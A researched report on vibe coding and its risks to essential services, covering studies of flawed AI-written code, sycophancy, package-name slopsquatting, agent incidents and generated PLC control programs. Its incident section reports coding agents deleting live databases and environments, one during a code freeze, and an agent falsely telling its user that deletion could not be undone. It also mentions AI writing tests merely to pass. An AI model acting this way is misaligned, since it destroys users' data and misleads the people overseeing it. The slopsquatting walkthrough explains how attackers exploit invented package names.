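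A program with faulty logic can still give a correct answer. Another program used made-up values for a guardrail's strength, 500 newtons, and a worker's mass, 70 kilograms. It compared the rail's strength with the worker's weight, about 687 newtons, and correctly reported that the rail was too weak. But the legal minimum is 890 newtons regardless of the worker's weight, and the program would have approved the same rail for a worker under about 51 kilograms. Uddin counted this as a silent failure, so the 45.3% is the share of working programs with wrong logic. Somewhat fewer gave a wrong verdict on their own test values.

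Programs relied on invented site data in 64.7% of the safety manager's cases, 82.0% of the foreman's and 87.3% of the worker's. These figures don't show how often a model makes up numbers unprompted, because Uddin had instructed all three to fill any gaps with realistic values so that the programs could run. In an ordinary chat, the reply might have been a question about the plank's strength. The worker's requests also left out numbers by design. The comparison still shows how someone who doesn't know which facts matter can end up with a program that relies on guesses.

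The 45.3% rate has other weaknesses. The judging model relied on its training for knowledge of the regulations. Two people who graded 90 of the programs agreed closely with it, but they were software developers, not safety specialists. The three tested models were small and are now old, and each had a single attempt and couldn't test its work. A current coding agent would probably do better, so the rate shouldn't be applied to one. Even with a better model, a correct calculator and a wrong one would still look alike to the foreman.

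### How people check in practice

*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 YouTube videos about vibe coding. Seven showed people at work, covering about 16 hours and 254 prompts. Two of these seven people were not trained programmers, and neither read the code. One spent nearly five hours on a web application without opening a file. When errors appeared, this streamer sent Claude Code 31 consecutive prompts containing only error messages, over about an hour, and at another point asked, "Is this error important? Do we need to fix it?" The streamer was frustrated and openly sceptical of the AI, and envied senior developers who would recognise the terms in the messages. More care would not have helped much, because the streamer had no way to investigate other than asking the model.

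Four of the five professionals in these sessions read at least some of the code. One, told that all the tests were passing, remarked that the AI "probably wrote the tests" to pass, then inspected the program's values directly and found a bug. The fifth accepted every change and never looked at the code. All five were performing for an audience, which may have encouraged some of them to exaggerate the vibe-coding style.

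For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 more. All 13 supervised the agent in some way. Nine were working in their own field and reviewed every change the agent made. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once.

Three others worked on unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code, which put them closer to the clinic manager's position. But they still watched the agent's decisions. Two refused software packages it tried to install, and the third used a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its state, to track down faulty code. Their general engineering knowledge helped them check the agent's work even where they couldn't or didn't read the details.

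The title is too strong, though, because the 13 developers knew that researchers were watching, and most of the evidence from the other 99 is self-reported. An early 2026 survey in *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) found that only about 45% of professionals who vibe code always check AI-generated code before using it.

### People overrate the security of their code

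The best-known experiment on misplaced trust is now mainly of historical interest. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five short security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and 14 could not. The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks. On a database task, 36% of the assisted group left the program open to injection attacks, compared with 7% of the unassisted group. Yet the assisted group rated their answers as more secure, on average, on every task. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to give insecure answers.

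The evidence that the assistant caused the insecurity was weaker than the study's fame suggests. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and controlled for participants' experience, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Other experiments set different tasks, so none is an exact replication, and their results are mixed. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists two. The first, with 58 students, came out shortly before the study by Perry and colleagues and found that assistance raised the rate of serious security bugs by less than 10%. The later one, with 25 students and professionals, found that GitHub Copilot improved security on the harder problem and made no significant difference on the easier one.

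Mousavi and colleagues had 44 professional developers complete two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. Copilot helped them produce working code. On the harder task, a login to Google's mail service, 20 of 22 people succeeded with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it. But nobody wrote a fully secure solution, with or without Copilot, although all of them knew that the researchers would assess security. In the other task, a secure connection to a server, all 44 left out the check that the server's certificate belongs to the server they meant to reach. That check is easy to forget because the connection works without it.

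When the participants rated their own work, they disagreed in only 11 of 88 cases that they had solved the task securely. Eight of those cases came from people working without Copilot and three from people using it, a difference that could be due to chance. The later evidence therefore supports the finding that people overrate the security of their code, but it doesn't establish that an assistant makes this worse. All these participants could program, so the experiments can't show how confident a clinic manager with no programming knowledge would be.

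### Asking the model whether the code is safe

Someone who can't read the code will naturally ask the model about it, but language models tend to agree with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A question like "My booking system is safe now, isn't it?" shows which answer the user wants. Sycophancy can also turn a user's mistaken idea into code. The streamer who sent 31 error messages suggested adding delays to fix a clash between simultaneous database writes. A programmer would normally use a lock, which makes one write wait for the other. A sycophantic model might simply add the delays, which would make the clash rarer and harder to notice.

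None of the experiments above measured sycophancy. The closest evidence is a follow-up test by Mousavi and colleagues, who reopened 38 of their participants' Copilot chats and asked for a review and improvements based on good security practice. For the server connection, Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption settings. It added the missing server check in 42% of cases and mentioned it in 45% of the rest. In about a third of all cases, it did neither. For the Google login, it never mentioned three protections that were missing from every solution.

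This request told the model to look for improvements, so a model can overlook what is missing even without pressure to agree. A user hoping for a yes would probably get a less critical review, but no one in the study tried that. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, adding "review your changes" to the prompt barely reduced the rate at which known flaws returned. The manager could instead tell the model to assume that her system has a serious flaw and find it. She would no longer be inviting reassurance, but a sycophantic model might then invent a flaw, and she couldn't tell a real one from a false alarm.

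Asking for a security review is worthwhile because it can remove faults with almost no effort, but a clean report is weak evidence that the software is safe.

### Do experts do any better?

A defender of vibe coding could reply that this sets an unfair standard. Experts also approve code they haven't read, and 44 professionals all missed the same server check. Models also produce warnings unprompted. In one of Mousavi and colleagues' sessions, Copilot generated code that accepted any certificate, followed by a note advising the developer to replace that part before real use. When the developer asked for a security check, Copilot fixed the fault.

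Models may well be getting better at raising risks unasked, but these studies used different models and tasks, so they can't establish a trend. A warning helps only if the user understands it and acts on it. That developer had rated their security knowledge as very high. Another participant with a strong security background asked Copilot for a review, received sensible advice about storing credentials, and finished the task without following it. The agents in Deng's experiment sometimes noted a risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, leaving whoever read the note to decide what to do about it.

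Fawzy and colleagues compared non-developers, novices and professionals, with 54 people in each group. All three groups agreed that AI-generated code is useful for prototypes but often flawed. But non-developers were more likely than professionals to send another prompt instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. The only people who reported never checking code before use were non-developers.

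The three groups differed modestly, and on several questions not at all. All three tended to agree that they test or review code carefully, but a non-developer may mean clicking through the pages. People who spent more hours a week coding without AI checked generated code more often, and once the researchers controlled for such habits, professional status no longer predicted who checked.

The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't show how many faults each group would find. Fawzy and colleagues note that no study has measured how the gap between confidence and actual quality varies with experience. An experiment by Perry and colleagues provides some indirect evidence from programmers. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25.3% of the assistant's outputs straight into their answers, compared with 6.7% for those with security experience. On two of the other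 tasks, the two groups copied at almost the same rate.

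## How such software reaches essential services, and what has gone wrong so far

A badly built booking system at one clinic harms that clinic's patients, but the same kind of fault can disrupt a hospital network, a bank or a waterworks if the code gets into its systems. This can happen when staff build tools for their own work, when suppliers sell products they vibe coded, or when programmers anywhere add AI-written code to the open-source components that other software relies on. An organisation can also give a coding agent the passwords to its live systems, which is how most of the well-documented incidents have happened so far.

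### Tools that staff build for themselves

A tool built by staff usually becomes part of an essential service gradually. For example, someone in a hospital builds a program that lists free beds because the official system is slow. Colleagues begin to use it, and a few months later another department is copying its figures into a daily report. By then the hospital depends on a program that its IT department never approved and may not know about.

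The best precedent is a spreadsheet error that didn't involve AI. In autumn 2020, Public Health England, the agency that then tracked infectious diseases, received positive Covid-19 test results from commercial laboratories as text files. An automatic process copied them into Excel templates for upload to the national system. The templates used an old file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Each test took up several rows, so a template was full at about 1,400 cases, and the process dropped any further cases without an error message. Between 25 September and 2 October, it dropped 15,841 cases. The people who tested positive had received their results, but contact tracers didn't get their names, so for days nobody warned others they might have infected.

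In *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, Fetzer and Graeber (2021) compared the parts of England that had lost many cases with those that had lost few. They linked the error to more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 deaths. Nobody disputes the number of missing cases, but the infection and death figures are statistical estimates, and the areas may have differed in other ways.

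Professionals made this mistake, since Public Health England's own developers had chosen the file format. Like the clinic's booking system, the format had a limit that nobody reaches while trying the software out. The manager tests her calendar with three bookings, and it might fail at three thousand. Vibe coding makes such tools more common and more powerful. A spreadsheet often stays on one office's computers, whereas a published application is open to the whole internet and can write to other systems.

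No comparable failure of a vibe-coded staff tool in an essential service appears to have become public.

### Products from suppliers

A hospital that forbids its staff to vibe code can still buy vibe-coded software. It sees a demonstration and a contract but rarely the source code, and it would have to ask the supplier how much of that code anyone had read.

Even a respectable supplier might not understand much of the code it sells. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that AI generates between 70% and 90% of Anthropic's code, and that Spotify's best developers had not written a line themselves between December and February. Those companies employ plenty of people who could review the code, but engineers told Nolan that other firms were using AI tools to give senior engineers' work to junior or less technical staff. One engineer, at a business software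 company in London, said that much of the resulting code "broke often" and that a far better-paid colleague then had to repair it. This is a single anonymous account, but hospitals should worry about buying software from a supplier whose own developer couldn't judge the code.

Nolan also spoke to David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code review. An AI assistant there had written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's system. Loker said the code would have taken down the live database if the company had released it, and that it might have passed a quick review.

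A documented failure of a supplier's vibe-coded product inside an essential service is harder to find. The nearest case is the live healthcare provider platform that Deng and colleagues found exposing customer information, but it isn't clear whether a supplier or the provider itself built it.

### Open-source components

Most programs consist largely of packages, which are ready-made components that programmers publish for anyone to use. One package often needs several others, so a water company can end up running code by people it has never heard of. Faults in AI-written code can therefore reach the company even if neither it nor its suppliers use AI.

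The most systematic count of such faults is Vibe SecurityRadar, a public tracker that a Georgia Tech lab has run since May 2025. According to its methods page, the tracker starts with published security advisories. It looks for the commit that fixed each flaw, then uses the repository's history to find the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines. It checks that earlier commit for marks that some 40 AI coding tools can leave, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address. Finally, a language model examines the code to assess whether the marked commit caused the flaw.

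Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had confirmed 74 cases by 20 March 2026, of which Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* lists 14 as critical and 25 as high risk. On 24 March the total was 78, out of 46,831 advisories scanned. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that monthly cases rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, with more than a week of March still to be counted.

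Dividing one number by the other gives 0.17%, which is not a reliable estimate of the share of vulnerabilities caused by AI. Only 24% of the advisories, or roughly 11,200, came with a fix that the tracker could follow. Among those, it can recognise AI-written code only if traces of the AI tool remain. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, called the count a lower bound and said that the remaining flaws were not necessarily the work of humans. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 advisories. Its developers rely heavily on vibe coding but have removed most of the traces, so the lab could confirm only about 20 cases.

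Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that the true figure for open-source software was probably between 400 and 700, an informed guess extrapolated from projects like OpenClaw. The tracker doesn't cover closed-source code, which includes most suppliers' products and most staff tools. Lovable's missing access rules received a public identifier, CVE-2025-48757, only because outsiders went looking for them.

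The count could also be too high. The lab warns that its language model may misjudge borderline cases, and some of the 78 flaws may have been missed by a careful reviewer, which isn't vibe coding in the narrow sense. Growth in the amount of AI-written code can also explain at least part of the steep rise, since more code will contain more flaws even if its quality stays the same. Claude Code alone was making over 4% of all public commits on GitHub by early 2026.

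A published vulnerability also shows only that an attack was possible, not that anyone carried one out. The tracker lists a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library for small devices, and attributes it to a coding agent called Devin. The flaw's severity is only medium, and an attacker would need physical access to the device. It still illustrates how such code can reach essential services, because an encryption library can end up inside equipment whose buyers have never heard of Devin.

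### Invented package names

A coding agent can also install malicious code by inventing a package name. When a model writes a program, it lists the packages the program needs, and sometimes one of them doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But almost anyone can publish a package under an unused name on the main public registries. If an attacker has already claimed the invented name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

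The attack depends on models inventing the same package names repeatedly. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models and checked every package name. On average, at least 5.2% of the names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from openly available models were invented. The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, so an attacker could collect likely names just by using the models. These models are now old, and newer agents can look up a name before installing it, but that doesn't help if the attacker has already registered it.

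To test the idea, security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package under a name that models kept inventing. Within three months it had more than 30,000 downloads. He also found the name in the installation instructions of a public project from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, so it had spread to people who may never have used a model.

A professional might notice an unfamiliar package and refuse it, as two developers did in the study by Huang and colleagues, but the clinic manager's app builder installs packages without showing her their names. No slopsquatting attack on an essential service seems to have been reported.

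### Agents with live credentials

An agent with access to a live system can do damage without writing any faulty software, because a single command may be enough.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an application with Replit's agent and posted publicly about it as he went. On 18 July he wrote, in a post that The Stack reproduces, that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze and shutdown and deletes our entire database". A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change the live system. According to Fortune (2025), which draws on his posts, the deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

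The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. Replit's introductory documentation had already described the rollback feature, which covered database changes. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive that also confirms the company could recover the data and concludes that this was not a catastrophic software failure.

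Both sides agree that the agent deleted a live database and that the data survived. The reason for the deletion is less certain. When Lemkin pressed the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment", according to Tom's Hardware. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to account for a mistake will write something that sounds like an explanation, and the same agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Much of the press nevertheless treated it as a confession. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, which left the agent able to change the database, when he needed a lock that would prevent changes.

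Whether he counts as a non-expert is debatable. Fortune calls him both a software engineer and a tech entrepreneur, and other accounts describe him as an investor. He knew the software business well, but at first he seems to have believed a false statement that he could have corrected by reading the product's documentation.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose case Nolan reports, was using Claude Code to update a website when the tool began to destroy the live version, including the network, the services and a database with years of course material. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not tell the live system from duplicates it was supposed to remove. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data. Grigorev wrote afterwards that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it both plan and carry out the changes. Claude Code can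 prompt users for permission before it acts, but some programmers turn this off to save time.

### The disputed outages at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing to many organisations, so a serious failure there can reach hospitals and banks that have never used a coding agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI tool had caused a failure at AWS two months earlier. According to The Standard's summary of the report, engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. The agent reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second person had to approve its changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

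Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a role with the wrong access permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. No customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the same report's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

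These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro made the change, and an agent can delete only what its permissions allow. Amazon says it has since made peer review compulsory for access to live systems, which fits the report that it had no such rule before. The length of the interruption is unclear, because Amazon called it brief without giving a figure. The people involved were engineers, and the service was a billing tool that nobody's safety depended on.

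The second dispute concerned Amazon's online shop. In early March 2026, more than 22,000 users reported problems with its website and app, and some could not see prices or pay (Fortune, 2026). Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time. The Financial Times then obtained a briefing note for an internal meeting about recent outages. The note, quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Nolan, CNBC later reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

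Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it reviewed had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon describes the cause as unrelated to AI, which is hard to reconcile with its own account, although an outdated wiki page can also mislead a human reader. It also denied introducing a new approval rule for engineers who work with AI. The Financial Times has corrected some of its original claims.

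If Amazon is right, vibe coding did not cause the March outages. But the briefing note shows that someone inside the company had seen a pattern. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion was a colleague correcting a mistake or the company trying to avoid embarrassment. An unnamed Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether", but did not connect this to any particular outage.

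Of these four cases, only Lemkin's might have involved a non-expert. In the two deletions and the AWS interruption, the person or the agent had permission to do something irreversible or disruptive, and nothing stopped them. Grigorev and the engineers at AWS had accidents despite their programming skill, so a utility can't rule out this kind of accident by letting only professionals use agents.

### The outages of November 2026

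A cluster of failures between 11 and 17 November 2026 led to much speculation about AI. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the explanations each organisation gave in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a report for the Associated Press.

| Date | Organisation | What stopped working | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace services | A failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
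| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flight departures across the US, for more than four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some customers' transactions, which were delayed | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Routine maintenance, and patching according to the director of national intelligence |

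The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that an attacker had caused them, and the companies also reported no evidence of either. A cyberattack that breached an unclassified CIA system became public the following week, but nobody has tied it to the outages.

AI played an indirect part in the disruption of the NSA's internal network. AI tools had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language widely used to run websites, and organisations were rushing to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching. Nobody has reported that AI wrote the flawed code or the faulty update. The disruption also shows how far the effects of flaws in a single open-source component such as PHP can reach.

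Microsoft said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". The other companies gave the Associated Press no further comment, so outsiders don't know who or what wrote the code that failed at JPMorgan Chase or Apple. Both may use coding agents heavily, but an unexplained bug is not evidence of vibe coding, because large companies had failed updates long before these tools existed.

### Attackers need less expertise too

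The tools that let a clinic manager build a booking system also let an attacker with little training build attack software. The faults described in earlier sections matter less to the attacker, because the program only has to work once and earlier failures do the attacker no harm.

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to study Siemens industrial controllers and prepare for attacks (NSA, 2026). The targets included energy, water treatment, chemical processing and food production. According to the full advisory, quoted in Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools.

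The headline overstates what happened. The activity consisted mainly of reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. Siemens said the advisory described new ways to exploit controllers that owners had set up insecurely, not a new flaw in its products. The agencies' advice is therefore conventional, starting with installing security patches and keeping controllers off the internet.

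Vibe coding may also make vulnerabilities easier for attackers to find. Zhao points out that millions of developers use the same few models, which tend to repeat the same mistakes. An attacker who finds one mistake can look for it in thousands of other projects.

### Whether any physical failure has been traced to vibe coding

No public report appears to have traced a physical infrastructure failure, such as a power cut, a contaminated water supply or a rail accident, to vibe-coded software. The incidents above involved lost data, interrupted websites and published vulnerabilities. In late July 2026, attacks on industrial controllers disrupted water utilities in more than 30 Minnesota communities, Smart Industry reports. The suspects are Iranian hackers, and the report doesn't attribute the disruption to vibe-coded software at the utilities.

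This is fairly good evidence that vibe coding hasn't yet caused a major disaster. Investigators would examine a long regional blackout closely and would probably find the program that failed, even if they didn't establish how its author wrote it.

It is much weaker evidence about smaller failures. The public knows about Lemkin's and Grigorev's databases because both men chose to write about them, and about the Amazon dispute because someone showed journalists an internal document. If a water company's AI-generated reporting tool dropped a week of readings, the company might correct the figures and tell nobody. Its engineers might not even know that a model had written the tool, especially if the tool came from a supplier or its author had removed the marks that Vibe Security Radar looks for. Even with its records, Amazon could not settle in public what part AI had played in its outages.

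The absence of disasters is also weak evidence about the next few years. Most of this software is less than two years old, and operators of industrial plants tend to replace their systems slowly, so very little of it may be running where it could cause physical harm. Failures could still be frequent once many such programs are in use.

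## Generated control programs for industrial plants

Few generated programs control real machinery yet, so the best evidence of how they would behave comes from tests on simulated plants. In the most thorough of these, from October 2026, a strong language model usually succeeded with simple machines but failed in about three-quarters of cases where separate jobs shared equipment.

### The scan cycle

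A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs its whole program over and over, unlike the clinic's booking system, which responds only when somebody clicks. It repeats the program perhaps a hundred times a second on a fast machine and once a second in a slow chemical process. In each pass, called a scan, the controller reads its sensors, runs the logic on those readings, and then sets its outputs, such as the signal that keeps a pump running.

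Suppose a pump at a waterworks fills a tank and should stop when the tank is 90% full. In one scan, the controller reads a level of 89%, compares it with the limit, and keeps the pump on. In a later scan, it reads 90% and switches the pump off, but the pump takes a few seconds to stop, so the level rises slightly further. The plant's response to one scan's outputs becomes the input to later scans, and a program with correct arithmetic can still overfill the tank if it ignores how the pump behaves.

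The program also carries information from one scan to the next, such as the time left on a timer or the current step in a sequence. An error in one scan can therefore cause problems many scans later.

In most of the studies below, models wrote programs in Structured Text, a PLC language that resembles Pascal. A program that compiles has valid grammar and data types, but it may still control the plant incorrectly, because the compiler has no information about the physical equipment, such as a tank.

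### A gripper that lifts too soon

In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a machine that has to grip a part and lift it. The generated program commands the gripper to close, waits for a fixed time, and commands the lift to rise. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper takes longer to close than the program waits, the lift rises without the part.

In one of their easiest tasks, a gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close and the program runs every 10 milliseconds. A program that waited 0.15 seconds, or 15 scans, would work with a gripper that closes in 0.12 seconds and fail with one that takes 0.18, although both are within the specification. Someone who tried the program on a new, fast machine would see it work every time. A longer wait would cover the whole range, but the program would still fail if the part were missing. The sound solution is to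 wait until the sensor shows that the gripper is holding something.

The standing instructions for the models in the study even included a warning about this: "an output command is not proof that its physical action has finished".

### One hundred tasks in a simulated plant

Kim and colleagues studied 2,201 PLC project files, wiring drawings, equipment manuals and similar documents from real installations, and designed 100 new tasks based on the control problems in them. Half the tasks involve moving devices into position, and half involve handling materials. For each task, a model receives a description of the machine, its signals, its timing and its safety rules, and writes a program. A simulator then runs the program scan by scan under several conditions, such as a slower gripper or a different starting position, for a total of 473 combinations of task and condition.

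The difficulty level depends on how much the program has to coordinate:

- **Easy (30 tasks):** a single function, such as pushing one product out of its pocket without disturbing the others.
- **Medium (40 tasks):** several functions within one job, such as preparing a product and timing its transfer into a moving pocket.
- **Hard (30 tasks):** independent jobs that share equipment. In one task, assembly, inspection, rework and removal all use the same rotating table, and every tool must be clear before the table turns.

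The study scores success and safety separately. A program succeeds if the plant reaches the required state in time and by permitted steps. It violates safety if it ever breaks a stated rule, such as an interlock, which is a condition that must hold before a machine may move. A program can therefore complete its task but break a safety rule along the way, or fail harmlessly by doing nothing.

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall success rate of the six models tested, at 62.65%, just ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash at 61.17%. It wrote three separate programs for each task.

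| GPT-5.5 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion control, task succeeded | 73.33% | 75.58% | 15.97% |
| Motion control, safety rule broken | 1.67% | 7.05% | 65.12% |
| Material handling, task succeeded | 97.83% | 93.06% | 27.87% |
| Material handling, safety rule broken | 0% | 1.77% | 32.24% |

Across both kinds of task, it succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases, 84.09% of medium cases and 24.51% of hard ones. The need to coordinate separate jobs may not explain the whole drop, because the hard tasks are also much bigger. A hard motion task has 128 signals on average, compared with nine for an easy one. The distinction would matter little to a plant operator, since a real production line tends to be both large and full of shared equipment.

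Kim and colleagues also measure how often a program that looks acceptable beforehand goes wrong in the plant. They call this the execution gap. If A is the set of cases whose program passed a preliminary check, F the cases where the task failed, and W the cases with a safety violation, then

execution gap = |A ∩ (F ∪ W)| ÷ |A|

GPT-5.5's programs passed the check in 1,393 of 1,419 cases. Of those, 289 failed the task without an observed violation, 215 failed and broke a safety rule, and 16 completed the task but broke a rule. In total, 520 of the 1,393 cases (37.33%) failed the task, broke a safety rule, or both. Of these, somebody watching the machine would be most likely to approve the 16 that completed the task.

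The preliminary check examines only the program's format and declared signals, and doesn't compile it. The 37.33% therefore does not mean that more than a third of properly tested programs fail. Requiring programs to compile may not lower the figure much, though. In a separate part of the study, 94 programs passed the compiler of CODESYS, a widely used PLC programming system, and 179 of their 452 cases (39.6%) still ended in failure or a violation.

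The most common failure across all the models was a program that didn't properly finish the job by the deadline. Doubling the time allowed raised GPT-5.5's success rate by only 1.34 percentage points, so few of these programs were merely slow. A machine that stalls is usually less dangerous than one that collides with something, but a waterworks pump that never starts can leave people without water.

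The reliability of these figures depends on the simulator. The scoring looks sound, because correct reference programs passed all 473 cases and each of 542 deliberately faulty programs triggered the rule it was meant to break. Kim and colleagues also revised 18 tasks in response to a review by four practitioners. It is less certain that the simulation behaves like real machinery, because it leaves out contact forces and bending, and the researchers have not compared it with measurements from physical equipment.

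The models also had only one attempt at each program and, unlike a typical coding agent, couldn't compile it, run it or see the result. Stronger models have appeared since. But the task descriptions specified every signal and timing range, and a plant worker with no programming experience would probably leave some of that out.

### When the program and its checks share a mistake

LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC are systems that give the model more help by having it write a program, check it with various tools, and repair any problems it finds. Kim and colleagues adapted all four to their benchmark and ran each with GPT-5.5.

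| Method, all with GPT-5.5 | Cases in which the task succeeded |
|---|---|
| AutoPLC | 63.00% |
| No workflow, one attempt | 61.10% |
| LLM4PLC | 57.93% |
| SemaPLC | 55.39% |
| Agents4PLC | 52.85% |

None of the four workflows differed from the single attempt by more than chance could explain. Some did better on particular groups of tasks, but none improved both success and safety throughout. The versions tested also differ somewhat from the original systems. For example, Kim and colleagues had to rebuild Agents4PLC from its published description, and they left out the engineer who gives feedback in LLM4PLC.

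One reason for the poor return is that many of the checks don't involve the machine. A compiler checks the language. LLM4PLC's proof covered a model of its plan, so it could miss an error made in turning the plan into code. Another reason is that formal verification, in which a computer proves that a program meets stated requirements, is slow. It ran out of time on 63 of LLM4PLC's 100 tasks and 69 of Agents4PLC's.

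Agents4PLC's checks finished and fully approved its programs for 11 tasks. Those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases with no observed violations, though the 11 tasks may have been easier than the rest. All three failures came from one program, which had to make a gripper release a part onto a receiver.

A sensor labelled X22 turns on when the receiver has received the part. GPT-5.5 wrote its program as if X22 meant that the receiver was ready, so the program waited for X22 before opening the gripper. But X22 could not turn on until the gripper opened, so the gripper stayed shut for all 1,600 scans under all three test conditions.

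The checks should have caught this, but the same language model had derived them from the same description. They repeated the mistake by requiring X22 to be on before the gripper opened. The verification tool then checked every possible combination of sensor readings, including those with X22 already on, and correctly proved that the program obeyed the rule. It had no model of the plant, so it could not detect that X22 would never turn on by itself.

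The simulator exposed the problem because its sensor responded only when the part arrived. An engineer could also have found it by comparing the rule with the signal list. Asking the same model for more checks might have produced more rules with the same error.

### Comparing the outputs after every scan

A program can also do the wrong thing for a few hundredths of a second and then recover, so anyone who checks only the final state will miss the error. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, tested for such errors with 301 smaller tasks. The typical task has two inputs, two outputs and a reference program of 29 lines, which the model never sees. The researchers fed the same inputs to the generated program and the reference and compared all outputs after every scan.

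The study tested eight models, each with four ways of generating the code. Of the 9,632 results, 83.99% compiled, but only 72.07% matched the reference throughout. So about one in seven of the programs that compiled was wrong in some respect.

One of the failures involved a shift register, a row of stored values that all shift one place at a time. Plants can use one to track products on a conveyor, with 1 for an occupied position and 0 for an empty one. If four positions are full (1111) and the belt advances with no new product, the register should read 0111. The program, written by GPT-4o, copied the new 0 into the first position, then copied the first position into the second, and so on, until the register read 0000. On a conveyor, the controller would have lost track of three products. Two scans later, a reset cleared both the program's register and the reference's, so the two matched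 again.

Chen and colleagues counted how many of 157 faulty results from five models they would have missed by checking fewer scans. Checking only the last scan would have missed 98. Checking every fifth scan, plus the first and last, would have missed 34 (21.66%).

Some of these errors would do no harm in a real plant. A heavy pump hardly reacts to a signal that is wrong for 10 milliseconds, but a counter or an alarm might respond to it. Chen's test has no simulated plant, so it can't separate harmless errors from dangerous ones, and it counts every mismatch as a failure. The test is better evidence that compiling proves little about whether a program is correct than of how often machinery would misbehave.

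Models also did worse on tasks that needed longer programs. When they wrote the program in one go, 87.17% of results were correct for tasks whose reference program had 20 lines or fewer, compared with 48.61% for those with more than 80 lines.

Chen and colleagues then built their own workflow, CycleGen. The model first writes some tests, then writes five versions of the program in a separate conversation. CycleGen repairs versions that don't compile, runs the tests and picks the version that does best. This raised the share of correct programs from 74.63% to 83.31%, but the model had to read and write more than nine times as much text. Well over half of the gain came simply from generating five versions and taking the first that compiled.

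The tests were less reliable than that improvement suggests. In a smaller trial, the correct reference programs passed only 75 of 138 sets of model-written tests. Writing the tests in a separate conversation prevents the model from fitting them to its code, but it can still make the same mistake about the requirements in both the code and the tests, as GPT-5.5 did with X22.

### A more favourable study from ABB

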